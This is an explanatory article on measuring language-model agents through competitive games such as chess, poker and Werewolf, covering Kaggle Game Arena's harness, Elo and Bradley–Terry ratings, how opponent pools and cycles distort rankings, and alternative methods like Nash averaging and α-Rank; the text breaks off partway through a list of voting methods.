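# Evaluating language-model agents in competitive strategy games: benchmark validity, opponent pools and shifting meta-games

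## Strategy games, opponent pools and ratings

Game-based evaluation compares language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play games against one another. The games include chess, poker, the video game StarCraft and Werewolf, a parlour game in which a few players with a secret identity try to avoid being voted out by the others. A statistical method turns many results into one rating per player. These ratings use the same mathematics as human chess ratings and have the same limitation, which is that a rating summarises results against particular opponents. For language models, the opponents change within months as companies release new models and withdraw old ones.

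Much of the recent work comes from Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google launched in August 2025 on Kaggle, its data-science competition site.

### Why evaluators turned to games

Language models are usually tested on a fixed list of questions with known answers. Google's launch statement for the platform, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, makes two criticisms of such lists. Models learn from internet text that may contain the answers, so they may answer correctly from memory. Also, once the best models all score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is better.

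Some evidence supports the second complaint, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between the first and fifth best scores on each with an estimate of the gap that chance could produce. They rated saturation high or very high on 29 of the 60. Their estimate allows a lot for chance because it uses the square root of the number of questions, which keeps the largest benchmarks from dominating. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as one of 100. Using the full number would lower the saturation scores but leave the order of the benchmarks much the same. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. The complaint about leaked answers is less clear. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which introduces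 a benchmark that keeps adding new text, notes in its review of earlier work that leaked questions can inflate scores without reordering a leaderboard, so saturation is probably the worse problem for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better.

Another option is to have people vote for the better of two models' replies. New questions keep coming and there is no maximum score, but the votes are subjective. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the platform's technical report, adds that human and machine judges tend to favour long and flattering answers.

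A game needs no judge because its rules determine who won. It also gets harder automatically because, as Google put it at the launch, "difficulty increases with the opponent's intelligence". Google conceded that Stockfish, a specialised chess program, would beat every one of the language models, but the aim was to compare general-purpose models on a task they were not built for.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, chess games can also leak into training data. Millions are available online, and The Spectator's *LLM chess* points out that the models have presumably taken in many of them. Memory helps most in the opening, though, and after thirty moves a game has usually reached a position that nobody has played before. Second, some games do have a ceiling. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the platform to ten games, including checkers, where perfect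 play by both sides always ends in a draw. Two perfect checkers players would be as hard to tell apart as two models with full marks on a quiz, but current models are far from playing that well.

The larger drawback is that a test whose difficulty comes from the opponents has no fixed standard. An 80% win rate means something different when the opponents change, whereas a score of 80% on a fixed list of questions means the same thing from year to year.

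### One chess move through a harness

A language model reads and writes text, so it plays through a harness, which is the software and prompts that show it the game state, read its move and handle errors. The model and its harness together form the agent that competes.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a prompt from a late endgame. Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5, and White has only a king, on h3. It is Black's turn. The harness sends the position in a compact one-line notation, followed by every move of the game so far. The model's instructions are to play Black's strongest move, which must be legal, and to reason step by step before giving a final answer in a set format. The prompt does not list the legal moves.

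The prompt contains both the position and the move list because some early models misread the position notation but handled the move list well. It asks for the "strongest" move because a model might otherwise reasonably interpret the request as an invitation to a friendly game.

Suppose the model answers Rf2, which is illegal because Black's own king on f3 blocks the rook's way down to f2. The harness sends back one line saying that the move was not legal and asking for another, without giving a reason. The model has three retries, and a fourth failure loses the game, even if the model is a rook and a pawn ahead.

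Now suppose that it answers Rh5. The rook gives check along the edge of the board, Black's king guards g2, g3 and g4, and White's king has no escape. Strictly, the notation should end with a sign for checkmate, but the harness accepts the move without it. The platform stores every move, but according to Plomecka and colleagues, the rating calculation uses only the names of the two players, which game they played and a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw or 0 for a loss.

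A player who gets checkmated and a player who fails four times to produce a legal move both score zero. The Spectator reported that a majority of games in the 2025 launch exhibition ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' later tournament, the strongest models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. For models that need this many retries, a chess rating partly measures whether they can keep track of the pieces.

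Keeping track of the pieces is arguably part of chess, but whoever wrote the harness chose the size of the penalty. In the same project's poker games, a second illegal action in a row counts as a check or a fold, so the model loses at most that hand. In Werewolf, a model whose replies remain unreadable only forfeits its turn.

### Payoff tables, opponent pools and the meta-game

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which the choice of opponents decides which agents look strong. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Their payoff table lists the expected score of each agent (row) against each other agent (column), counting a draw as half a point.

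| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The entries here follow from the rules, but for language models evaluators have to estimate them from actual play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour, and 20,000 hands of poker, where luck plays a larger part.

The opponent pool is the set of players against which an agent is scored, with the share of games played against each. An agent's average score is its row of the payoff table, weighted by those shares. If 60% of the opponents play rock and the other two moves have 20% each, then paper scores

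0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7

while rock scores 0.5 and scissors 0.3.

If many players notice this and switch to paper, so that paper now has the 60% share and rock only 20%, scissors scores 0.7 and paper drops to 0.5. The scores change because the meta-game has changed, which is the mix of strategies in use among the players of a game at a given time. The payoff table is the same, and no agent plays better or worse than before. In a tournament between language models, the mix can shift when a company releases a new model or somebody rewrites the prompts of an old one.

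Researchers also use "meta-game" in a different sense. To rate models at Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set up a mathematical game, which they call a meta-game, where one side picks a role to test and two others pick models to play that role. They derive the ratings from the game's solution. "Evaluation game" is a less confusing name, because the moves are choices made for measurement and no one actually plays the game.

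### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

A payoff table grows quickly. The 39 models that Plomecka and colleagues rated form 741 pairs, and few readers want 741 numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces them with one number per player. It gives each player *i* a positive strength γ*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

A player of strength 3 should therefore beat a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. This platform counts a draw as half a win, so the formula predicts the average score. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. In the plain version of the method, these strengths make every player's predicted total score equal the player's actual total.

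Strengths of this kind spread over a huge range, so evaluators usually put them on the Elo scale, which takes its name from the chess statistician Arpad Elo. The conversion is *R* = 400 log₁₀ γ, and the prediction becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*)/400))

A rating lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 91%. With a lead of 100 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. Over 40 games that comes to between 25 and 26 points, for instance 20 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses.

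A single 40-game match is barely enough to distinguish a 100-point lead from no lead at all, because luck alone can easily move the result by 15 percentage points in either direction if no games are drawn. A full tournament does better because the ratings are also fitted to both players' results against everyone else.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. Game results therefore cannot determine the level of the scale, and the evaluator has to set it by choosing an anchor, which is a fixed opponent or group of entrants.

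Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model's rating to zero. In their chess tournament, that model was DeepSeek V3.2, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating, 1325. This number is its lead over DeepSeek V3.2 and is not comparable to a human club player's rating of 1325. To link their ratings roughly to outside ones, they also played the models against Stockfish at several skill levels, but they warn that the link is less reliable outside the range where Stockfish's levels have known ratings.

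Anchoring ratings to the weakest player causes problems when a leaderboard keeps adding models. If a new entrant is rated 150 points below the previous weakest, every other rating rises by 150 points even though no player has improved. Plomecka and colleagues avoid this by holding the average rating at its original value for the 15 agents that stayed unchanged between two releases of their leaderboard. This fixes the overall scale, but individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5, one of the 15, lost 27 points as the pool grew from 23 models to 39.

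### Four readings of a score

People take an agent's lead on a leaderboard to mean at least four different things, and they often shift from one meaning to another. Google's launch statement refers to "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence", but Plomecka and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, say their ratings apply only to the models, games and matches used to calculate them.

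1. **Success against this pool.** The agent did well against these opponents, in these proportions, through this harness. Enough games and honest bookkeeping are all that this claim needs.
2. **Success against future pools.** The agent will also do well against opponents that do not exist yet. This is a forecast, and the forecast has an obvious way to fail: Game Arena publishes its harnesses and complete game records, so anyone preparing a new entrant can study how the current leader plays.
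3. **Resistance to the worst opponent.** No opponent can do much better against the agent than the game itself allows. The strategy that scores highest against a given agent is the best response to it, and exploitability is the amount that a best response gains beyond the value of the game, the score that perfect play guarantees.
4. **General strategic ability.** The agent is good at planning, bluffing and adapting wherever the task calls for them, including in games that nobody has tried.

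Average results can be badly misleading about how exploitable an agent is. In rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counting as half a point, an agent that always plays rock and one that picks each move at random with equal probability both score 50% against an even mix of opponents. Against a pool with 60% scissors and 20% each of rock and paper, the rock player scores 70% and the random player still scores 50%, so a leaderboard would rank the rock player higher. But an opponent who always plays paper beats the rock player every time, so the rock player's exploitability is half a point per game. The random player's is zero, because every strategy averages 50% against it.

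General ability is the most ambitious of these claims, and Game Arena's expansion suggests that chess could not support it. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that the platform added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 because chess players see the whole board, whereas people in the real world rarely decide with complete information. Performance can also vary widely between games without hidden information. In the ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first of 39 models in chess and last in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which both players see everything. It produced more than twice as much text per turn in Dots and Boxes as any other model, so it may have had trouble reaching a move at all rather than choosing a good one, a difference that a rating cannot show.

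## Why a rating depends on who else is in the pool

The weighted average from the rock-paper-scissors example works for any payoff table. Write *pᵢⱼ* for agent *i*'s expected score against opponent *j* and *xⱼ* for the share of its games that are against *j*. The expected score of *i* is then

*Sᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *xⱼ* *pᵢⱼ*

Better play can raise the *pᵢⱼ*. The shares depend on who else enters and on how the organiser arranges the games.

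### When a change of opponents reverses a ranking

The gap between two agents *i* and *k* in the same pool is

*Sᵢ* − *Sₖ* = Σ*ⱼ* *xⱼ* (*pᵢⱼ* − *pₖⱼ*)

If agent *i* scores at least as well as agent *k* against every opponent, *k* cannot rank above *i* in any pool, because no opponent's share of the games is negative. But if *k* does better against even one opponent, *k* will rank above *i* in a pool with enough games against that opponent, even if *i* has the better average in other pools.

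A fairly small share of games may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose *i* leads *k* by 5 percentage points on average against the rest of the pool but trails by 20 points against one opponent. Then *k* ranks above *i* once that opponent accounts for more than a fifth of the games.

Changing the mix of opponents can reverse two agents' ranking even without a rock-paper-scissors pattern. For example, one chess agent might score 80% against weak opponents and 40% against strong ones, while a steadier agent scores 65% and 55%. If 60% of the opponents are weak, the first agent leads 64% to 61%. If only 40% are weak, it trails 56% to 59%.

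One agent ranks above another in every pool only if it does at least as well against every possible opponent, which is hard to check because some opponents haven't been built yet. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is always better. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that any agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. A tournament can show that a ranking is reversible by including one opponent against which the lower-ranked agent does better, but showing that no pool would reverse the ranking requires some assumption about the opponents left out.

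The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a higher-rated player has a better chance than a lower-rated one against every opponent. If real results followed the model perfectly, choosing different opponents would change only how precise the ratings are.

### Three agents and two clones

Results among three agents are intransitive when they form a cycle, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

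| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Three agents play a round-robin, a tournament where every entrant plays every other equally often. Each agent scores 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three average 50% and get the same rating.

Now somebody enters two clones of B, which are agents that play the same strategy as B. They could be the same model under new names. Each of the five entrants now has four opponents, and clones score 50% against each other:

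- A scores (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 60%
- each B scores (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 4 = 50%
- C scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 40%

To find the ratings, recall that the Bradley–Terry fit makes each player's predicted total equal the actual total, a property that Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Put the three Bs at zero. By symmetry A is then some number *d* of points above them and C the same number below. A's total is 2.4 points from four opponents, so

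3 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) + 1 / (1 + 10^(−2*d*/400)) = 2.4

which gives *d* ≈ 57. The ratings are about +57 for A, 0 for each B and −57 for C. They predict that A scores 58% against each B and 66% against C. Those predictions add up to the right total, but each one is wrong, and the last has the wrong winner: A in fact beats C only 30% of the time.

This error arises without any change to the agents, and it grows as more clones are added. As the number of Bs grows, the ratings approach +147, 0 and −147 for A, B and C, and the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Which agent is cloned also determines which one ranks first. Two clones of C would have put B on top, and two clones of A would have put C on top, so anyone can promote an agent by entering copies of one it beats.

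For A and C, meeting three Bs is the same as meeting one B three times as often, so an uneven schedule can distort the ratings in the same way without any clones. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever a payoff table departs from the Elo formula, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with as few pairings as possible. For the three agents above, that means two pairings, and the ratings fit the results of those games perfectly. If only A–B and B–C games take place, A ends 147 points above B and B 147 above C, so A leads C by 294. If only B–C and C–A games take place, B leads A by 294.

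Hamilton and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed schedule that links all the players, exactly one set of ratings balances the expected gains and losses. But many competitions pair players according to their current ratings, so the schedule changes with the results. This may be why ratings in such systems sometimes fail to settle.

Clones can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, the Elo fit predicts that A beats C only about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to a little over 60%. A does at least as well as B and C against every opponent, so it ranks first whatever the mix of agents, but the size of its lead over C depends on the number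 of copies of B and is a poor guide to how often A beats C.

### The transitive and cyclic parts of a payoff table

Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how to split a table of win rates into a part that a single rating per agent can express and a part that it can't. The method first converts each win rate *p* into the rating lead that would produce it, 400 log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 70% becomes +147 points, 30% becomes −147 and 50% becomes zero. The average of each agent's row then serves as its rating, and the differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the table. The remainder is the cyclic part, in which every agent's surplus against some opponents exactly cancels its deficit against others.

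For the original A, B and C, every row averages zero, so the table is entirely cyclic and the best fit with one number per agent is equal ratings. Adding the two clones of B raises A's row average to +59 and lowers C's to −59, which gives the table a transitive part. The split between the transitive and cyclic parts therefore depends on the pool, as the ratings do.

Elo ratings can reproduce every entry of the table if and only if, for every three agents, the lead of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first add up to zero. Clones do not affect this test, so the sum for A, B and C is 441 points however many copies of B there are.

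Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen, all from the 2010s. One AlphaGo version beat a second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. The ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because a table can have a large one without containing a single cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a family of such cases. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 beats everyone, so the order looks obvious. But player 1 collects only 1.10 points from the two opponents and player 2 collects 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. The Bradley–Terry fit puts player 2 about 77 points ahead and makes player 2 a 61%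 favourite in a match that player 1 usually wins. Splitting the table shows where the trouble is (values to the nearest five points):

| Pairing | Win rate | As a rating lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 55% | +35 | −135 | +170 |
| 2 against 3 | 95% | +510 | +340 | +170 |
| 1 against 3 | 55% | +35 | +205 | −170 |

The transitive part also puts player 2 ahead of player 1, by a wider margin than the fitted ratings do, because it averages rating leads instead of matching total scores. Elo needs the leads to add up, which is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. A player who is 35 points better than player 2 would have to be 545 points better than player 3, but player 1 is only 35 points better than player 3. A cautious player who narrowly beats everyone and an aggressive one who beats weak opponents heavily could easily produce results like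 these.

How much this matters depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues compared more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players with about 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games, all played by humans. They used a model with two numbers per player, which can represent either an order or a cycle. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the model's estimates formed a clean order. StarCraft looked less orderly, even among pairs with more than 200 games. In a separate test on payoff tables, mostly from computer players, they hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. Their model outperformed Elo by the widest margins on games with a reputation for cycles. Some rating methods allow for cycles or ignore clones, but they rely on their own assumptions.

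### Are real games most cyclic at middling skill?

How much the pool affects a rating may depend as much on the players' strength as on the choice of game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in games people play for enjoyment form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. A few strategies at the bottom lose to everything, and players near the tip can be exploited in few ways. In between, many styles of play beat one another in cycles.

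As part of their case, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a game leaves room for *n* bits of signalling while both results are still possible, then 2*ⁿ* strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Two players use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are. Each then looks up a prearranged table of who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem proves that long cycles exist, but an evaluator cannot infer from it how often ordinary agents will form them, and Czarnecki and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to play this way.

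"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" examines eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The researchers generated roughly 1,000 agents for each game by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random seed it used. Some of the programs tried to lose. The researchers then found an equilibrium, a mix of agents that no single agent beats on average, and took the agents in that mix as the top cluster. They removed those agents and repeated the procedure until none were left. A large cluster suggests many agents with no clear order among themselves. The largest clusters were in the middle of the order from strongest to weakest, and a ninth data set, from StarCraft II, showed a similar pattern.

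The choice of agents may explain some of this. The spinning top is narrow at the bottom partly because the researchers added programs that try to lose. At the strong end, a deep search on a tiny board can reach the end of the game, so changing the random seed has little effect on play. Because the researchers removed duplicates, the pool probably contained fewer distinct strong agents. The StarCraft data came from 900 agents that DeepMind had produced while training its AlphaStar program, with new agents learning to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the result describes AlphaStar's population and not necessarily StarCraft. The smooth curves in their plots don't confirm the spinning-top shape either, because the researchers fitted a curve that always has a single hump.

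Games between people give the hypothesis some support. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), applied the same clustering to more than 10,000 online games between people and found the largest clusters at mid-range ratings. The orderly chess results above also fit the hypothesis, but they come only from strong players, so they cannot show whether weaker players form more cycles.

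Several games in the simulations did not fit the pattern. Some were mathematical constructions, such as rock-paper-scissors and a game whose results follow the Elo formula exactly. The others included Colonel Blotto, where each side secretly divides its troops among several battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards. In Blotto and Kuhn poker, the clusters kept growing as the agents got stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues regard these as games designed for theoretical study rather than for fun. But Kuhn poker is a simplified version of the bluffing in full poker, so cycles may not fade among strong poker agents.

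Language models still play most board games well below perfection. If the spinning-top hypothesis applies to them, they are in the wide part of the top, where a single rating is least reliable. Only tournament records can show how common cycles are among them.

### How a population can circle without anyone getting stronger

In the clone example, somebody changed the pool from outside. In a live competition the pool also responds to the scores, because players copy what wins and abandon what loses. The usual mathematical model of this comes from evolutionary biology and goes by the name of replicator dynamics:

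d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* (*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, *Sᵢ* is that strategy's expected score and *S̄* is the population's average score. A strategy's share grows when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. In a game that divides one point between two players, *S̄* is always one half, even if everyone becomes much stronger.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the three agents from the clone example. Their scores work out as

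*S*(A) = 0.5 + 0.2(*b* − *c*)

*S*(B) = 0.5 + 0.2(*c* − *a*)

*S*(C) = 0.5 + 0.2(*a* − *b*)

In a pool of 60% B and 20% each of A and C, A scores 58%, B scores 50% and C scores 42%, so A's share grows and C's shrinks. Once A is common, C has the best score and starts to spread. Once C is common, B spreads, and the population returns to its starting mix.

The loop closes exactly. The growth rates of the three shares are 0.2(*b* − *c*), 0.2(*c* − *a*) and 0.2(*a* − *b*), which add up to zero, so the product *abc* stays at its starting value of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The population therefore never reaches an even mix, where the product would be 1/27, or about 0.037, and no agent goes extinct, because the product would then be zero. A's score swings between at least 42% and 58% without any change in how A plays.

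Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove a general version for games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If some equilibrium uses every strategy, the population's mix of strategies stays at a constant distance from it, by a standard measure of difference between mixes. From almost every starting mix, the population then repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. With three strategies the path is a simple loop, and *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) proves that loops also fill the space of mixes in a class of four-strategy games.

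Boone and Piliouras show that if no equilibrium uses every strategy, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out, so selection can remove weak play. For example, a fourth agent that loses equally often to A, B and C will disappear while the other three keep cycling. The population would improve at first and then cycle without improving, and an observer could not tell from the scores at any one moment which phase it was in.

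Perfect loops are a special case. *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* describes a version of the game where the reward for a win can differ in size from the penalty for a loss. The population spirals in towards the even mix if the reward is larger, and away from it if the reward is smaller. Boone and Piliouras note that common step-by-step versions of the process drift outwards, towards mixes where some strategies have almost vanished. New language models arrive in steps, and companies do not copy winners at a steady rate, so we should not expect regular cycles on a leaderboard. Still, cycles can occur without idealised players. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had people play repeated rounds against randomly chosen partners in a laboratory and observed persistent cycles in the group's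 choices.

### Why a rising rating does not prove progress

Suppose a developer keeps revising one agent to suit the leaderboard. The agent starts with B's strategy when B is common, and scores 50%. The developer switches to A's strategy and the score rises to 58%. Other developers do the same, so A becomes common and the score falls back to 50%. The developer then switches to C's strategy and the score returns to 58%. When C becomes common, the developer switches back to B's strategy.

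Each revision raised the score by eight points and beats the previous version 70% of the time, yet the fourth version is identical to the first. The same thing can happen in self-play, where a program trains by playing against its latest version. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat. Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 paper shows that this assumption fails in cyclic games.

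Developing agents to maximise a rating can also narrow their skills. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated a leaderboard that compares language models on users' prompts, where the mix of prompts affects ratings much as the mix of opponents does in a game. Each simulated model had separate levels for several skills, and each new entrant had to earn the highest Elo rating so far. Over 32 runs, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skills the first prompts over-represented. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made the narrowing worse. The simulation is far simpler than real model development, but it shows that ratings can keep rising while the range of skills shrinks.

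Researchers who evolve competing robots and programs ran into this problem long before language models, and they test for it by replaying old opponents. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes between historical progress, which is improvement against competitors from earlier generations, and global progress, which also includes competitors from later ones. A historical test would reveal the developer's circle as soon as the third version, C, played the first, B, and lost 70% of the games. But an agent can beat all of its ancestors and still lose to a style that never arose among them, so the paper also describes tests against opponents that evolved in a separate run of the same experiment.

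## Rating methods and what each one assumes

The two clones of B put A first because the Bradley–Terry fit weights every game equally, regardless of opponent. Other rating methods weight opponents differently or count something other than points. Each makes its own assumption, which matters most when results form cycles or several agents play alike.

### Online Elo

Arpad Elo's original method needs no payoff table. After each game it adjusts the ratings of the two players:

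*Rᵢ* ← *Rᵢ* + *K*(*S* − *P*)

Here *S* is player *i*'s score in the game, *P* is the score predicted from the two players' current ratings, and the opponent loses as many points as *i* gains. The constant *K* scales the update, and Elo's own updates correspond to a *K* of 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

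The update gives recent games more influence than old ones, which makes sense for a child learning chess but not for a language model that stays the same. Suppose two players start level, play 20 games with *K* = 32 and win ten each. The one who wins the first ten and loses the last ten finishes about 130 points behind the other. Few real sequences are this streaky, but an organiser who finishes one pairing before starting the next can easily produce long runs of wins. A smaller *K* reduces the effect, but ratings then need more games to approach the right level.

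### The batch Bradley–Terry fit

A batch fit uses all the games at once, so their order has no effect. Plomecka and colleagues start from a guess at the strengths and repeatedly replace each one using the rule

*γᵢ* ← *Wᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* [*nᵢⱼ* / (*γᵢ* + *γⱼ*)]

where *Wᵢ* is the player's total score and *nᵢⱼ* is the number of games between *i* and *j*. Online Elo is a step-by-step search for the same ratings: Balduzzi and colleagues show that its average adjustment is zero exactly when every player's predicted and actual totals match, as they do in the batch fit.

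The batch fit assumes that each player's strength stayed constant and that one number per player is enough to describe it. It also gives no finite estimate for a player who has won every game, because a higher strength always fits the record better. Programs usually add a small penalty for extreme strengths to prevent this.

Plomecka and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by redrawing games at random from each pair's record 500 times and refitting the ratings each time. These intervals account for luck in the games but not for the choice of opponents. With enough games, A's misleading lead over C in the clone example would have a very narrow interval.

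Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo to handle cycles by giving each player two more numbers, *u* and *v*, and adding *uᵢvⱼ* − *vᵢuⱼ* to the rating difference. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A together. On the three Go programs that ordinary Elo had misjudged, the extended version predicted the right favourite every time, and its predictions were within about five percentage points of the real win rates. It forecasts better than ordinary Elo, but the extra numbers don't determine who should rank first, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that people can still manipulate it by adding copies of an agent.

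### Glicko-2, TrueSkill and Whole-History Rating

Human players improve, get rusty and take breaks, and several rating systems allow for this. Glicko-2, which the chess site Lichess uses, stores a rating, an uncertainty *φ* and a volatility *σ* for each player. Before each rating period the uncertainty grows to √(*φ*² + *σ*²), so after a long absence a player's rating is very uncertain and moves quickly when they return.

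TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online video games, describes each player's skill as a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. It predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability

Φ((*μᵢ* − *μⱼ*) / √(2*β*² + *σᵢ*² + *σⱼ*²))

where *β* measures how much a player's form varies from game to game and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system widens every curve slightly before each game to allow for change. It can also rate individuals from team results, on the assumption that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances.

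Whole-History Rating estimates a curve of each player's strength over time. It assumes that ratings drift at random, with variance proportional to the time elapsed, and finds the curves that best explain all the games played. A result today can therefore change the estimate of how strong a player was last year.

Plomecka and colleagues considered rating systems that let skill change over time but chose a batch fit, because the weights of a fixed model version don't change and a new harness counts as a new entrant. This seems right. If an agent cannot improve, a method that allows for improvement discounts old games that are as informative as new ones. It may also mistake a change of opponents for a change of skill. If A plays mostly against B in spring and mostly against C in autumn, and does worse against C, the method may record a decline in A's skill that never happened.

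A developer may keep rewriting an agent's prompts under the same name, or a provider may update a model without announcing it. If the opponents stay the same, a drifting rating could be a useful warning of such changes.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to stop copies of an agent from affecting the ratings. Their evaluation game has two players, each of whom picks an agent, possibly at random. The payoff is *Lᵢⱼ*, the first agent's win rate against the second converted to a rating lead. The Nash average of agent *i* is its average lead over an equilibrium mix, which no agent beats on average:

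*Nᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *qⱼ* *Lᵢⱼ*

where *qⱼ* is agent *j*'s share of the mix. If several equilibria exist, the method takes the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads the shares most evenly.

If one agent beats all the others, it makes up the whole mix, and every other agent's rating depends only on results against it. In a pure cycle, all agents share the mix and have a rating of zero. Adding copies of an agent splits its share among them without changing any ratings, provided the equilibrium was unique beforehand.

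The method assumes that agents should be measured against the opponents a perfectly competent adversary would choose. The opponents an agent meets in practice may be completely different. One-sided results also cause a problem, because a 100% win rate corresponds to an infinite lead and has to be capped at some value.

### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) argues against using an equilibrium of this kind. In games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, equilibria can be very hard to compute, there may be many of them, and populations that adapt over time may not reach any of them. The paper instead ranks agents by how long each would dominate an evolving population.

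In the simplest version, everyone in the population plays the same agent until a single newcomer appears with a different one. Members occasionally copy one another, and the better-scoring agent is more likely to spread. Eventually the newcomer either takes over or disappears, and then another arrives. The probability of moving from one agent to a particular other one is

*η* (1 − *e*^(−*α*Δ)) / (1 − *e*^(−*αm*Δ))

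where Δ is the newcomer's payoff advantage, *m* is the population size, *α* is the strength of selection and *η* is one divided by the number of possible newcomers. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, *α-Rank* gives each of the three strategies a score of 0.33.

When *α* is very large, a newcomer takes over if it has any advantage and disappears if it has any disadvantage. A 51% win rate then counts as much as a 99% win rate, so small errors in the payoff table can change the ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many games are enough to avoid this. For ten agents whose win rates against any common opponent differ by at least five percentage points, its formula requires about 7,200 games per pairing for a 95% chance of recovering the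 exact ranking. Halving the gap would require four times as many. This is a worst-case guarantee and fewer games will often be enough, but the chess tournament on Game Arena had 40 games per pair.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or game as a voter who ranks the agents that took part. In a two-player game, a vote just names the winner. The votes give a margin *M*(*x*, *y*) for each pair, which is the number of times *x* finished ahead of *y* minus the number of times *y* finished ahead of *x*. They compare nine ways of turning votes into a ranking, including these three:

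- **Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for each opponent with a margin in the agent's favour and half a point for each tie.
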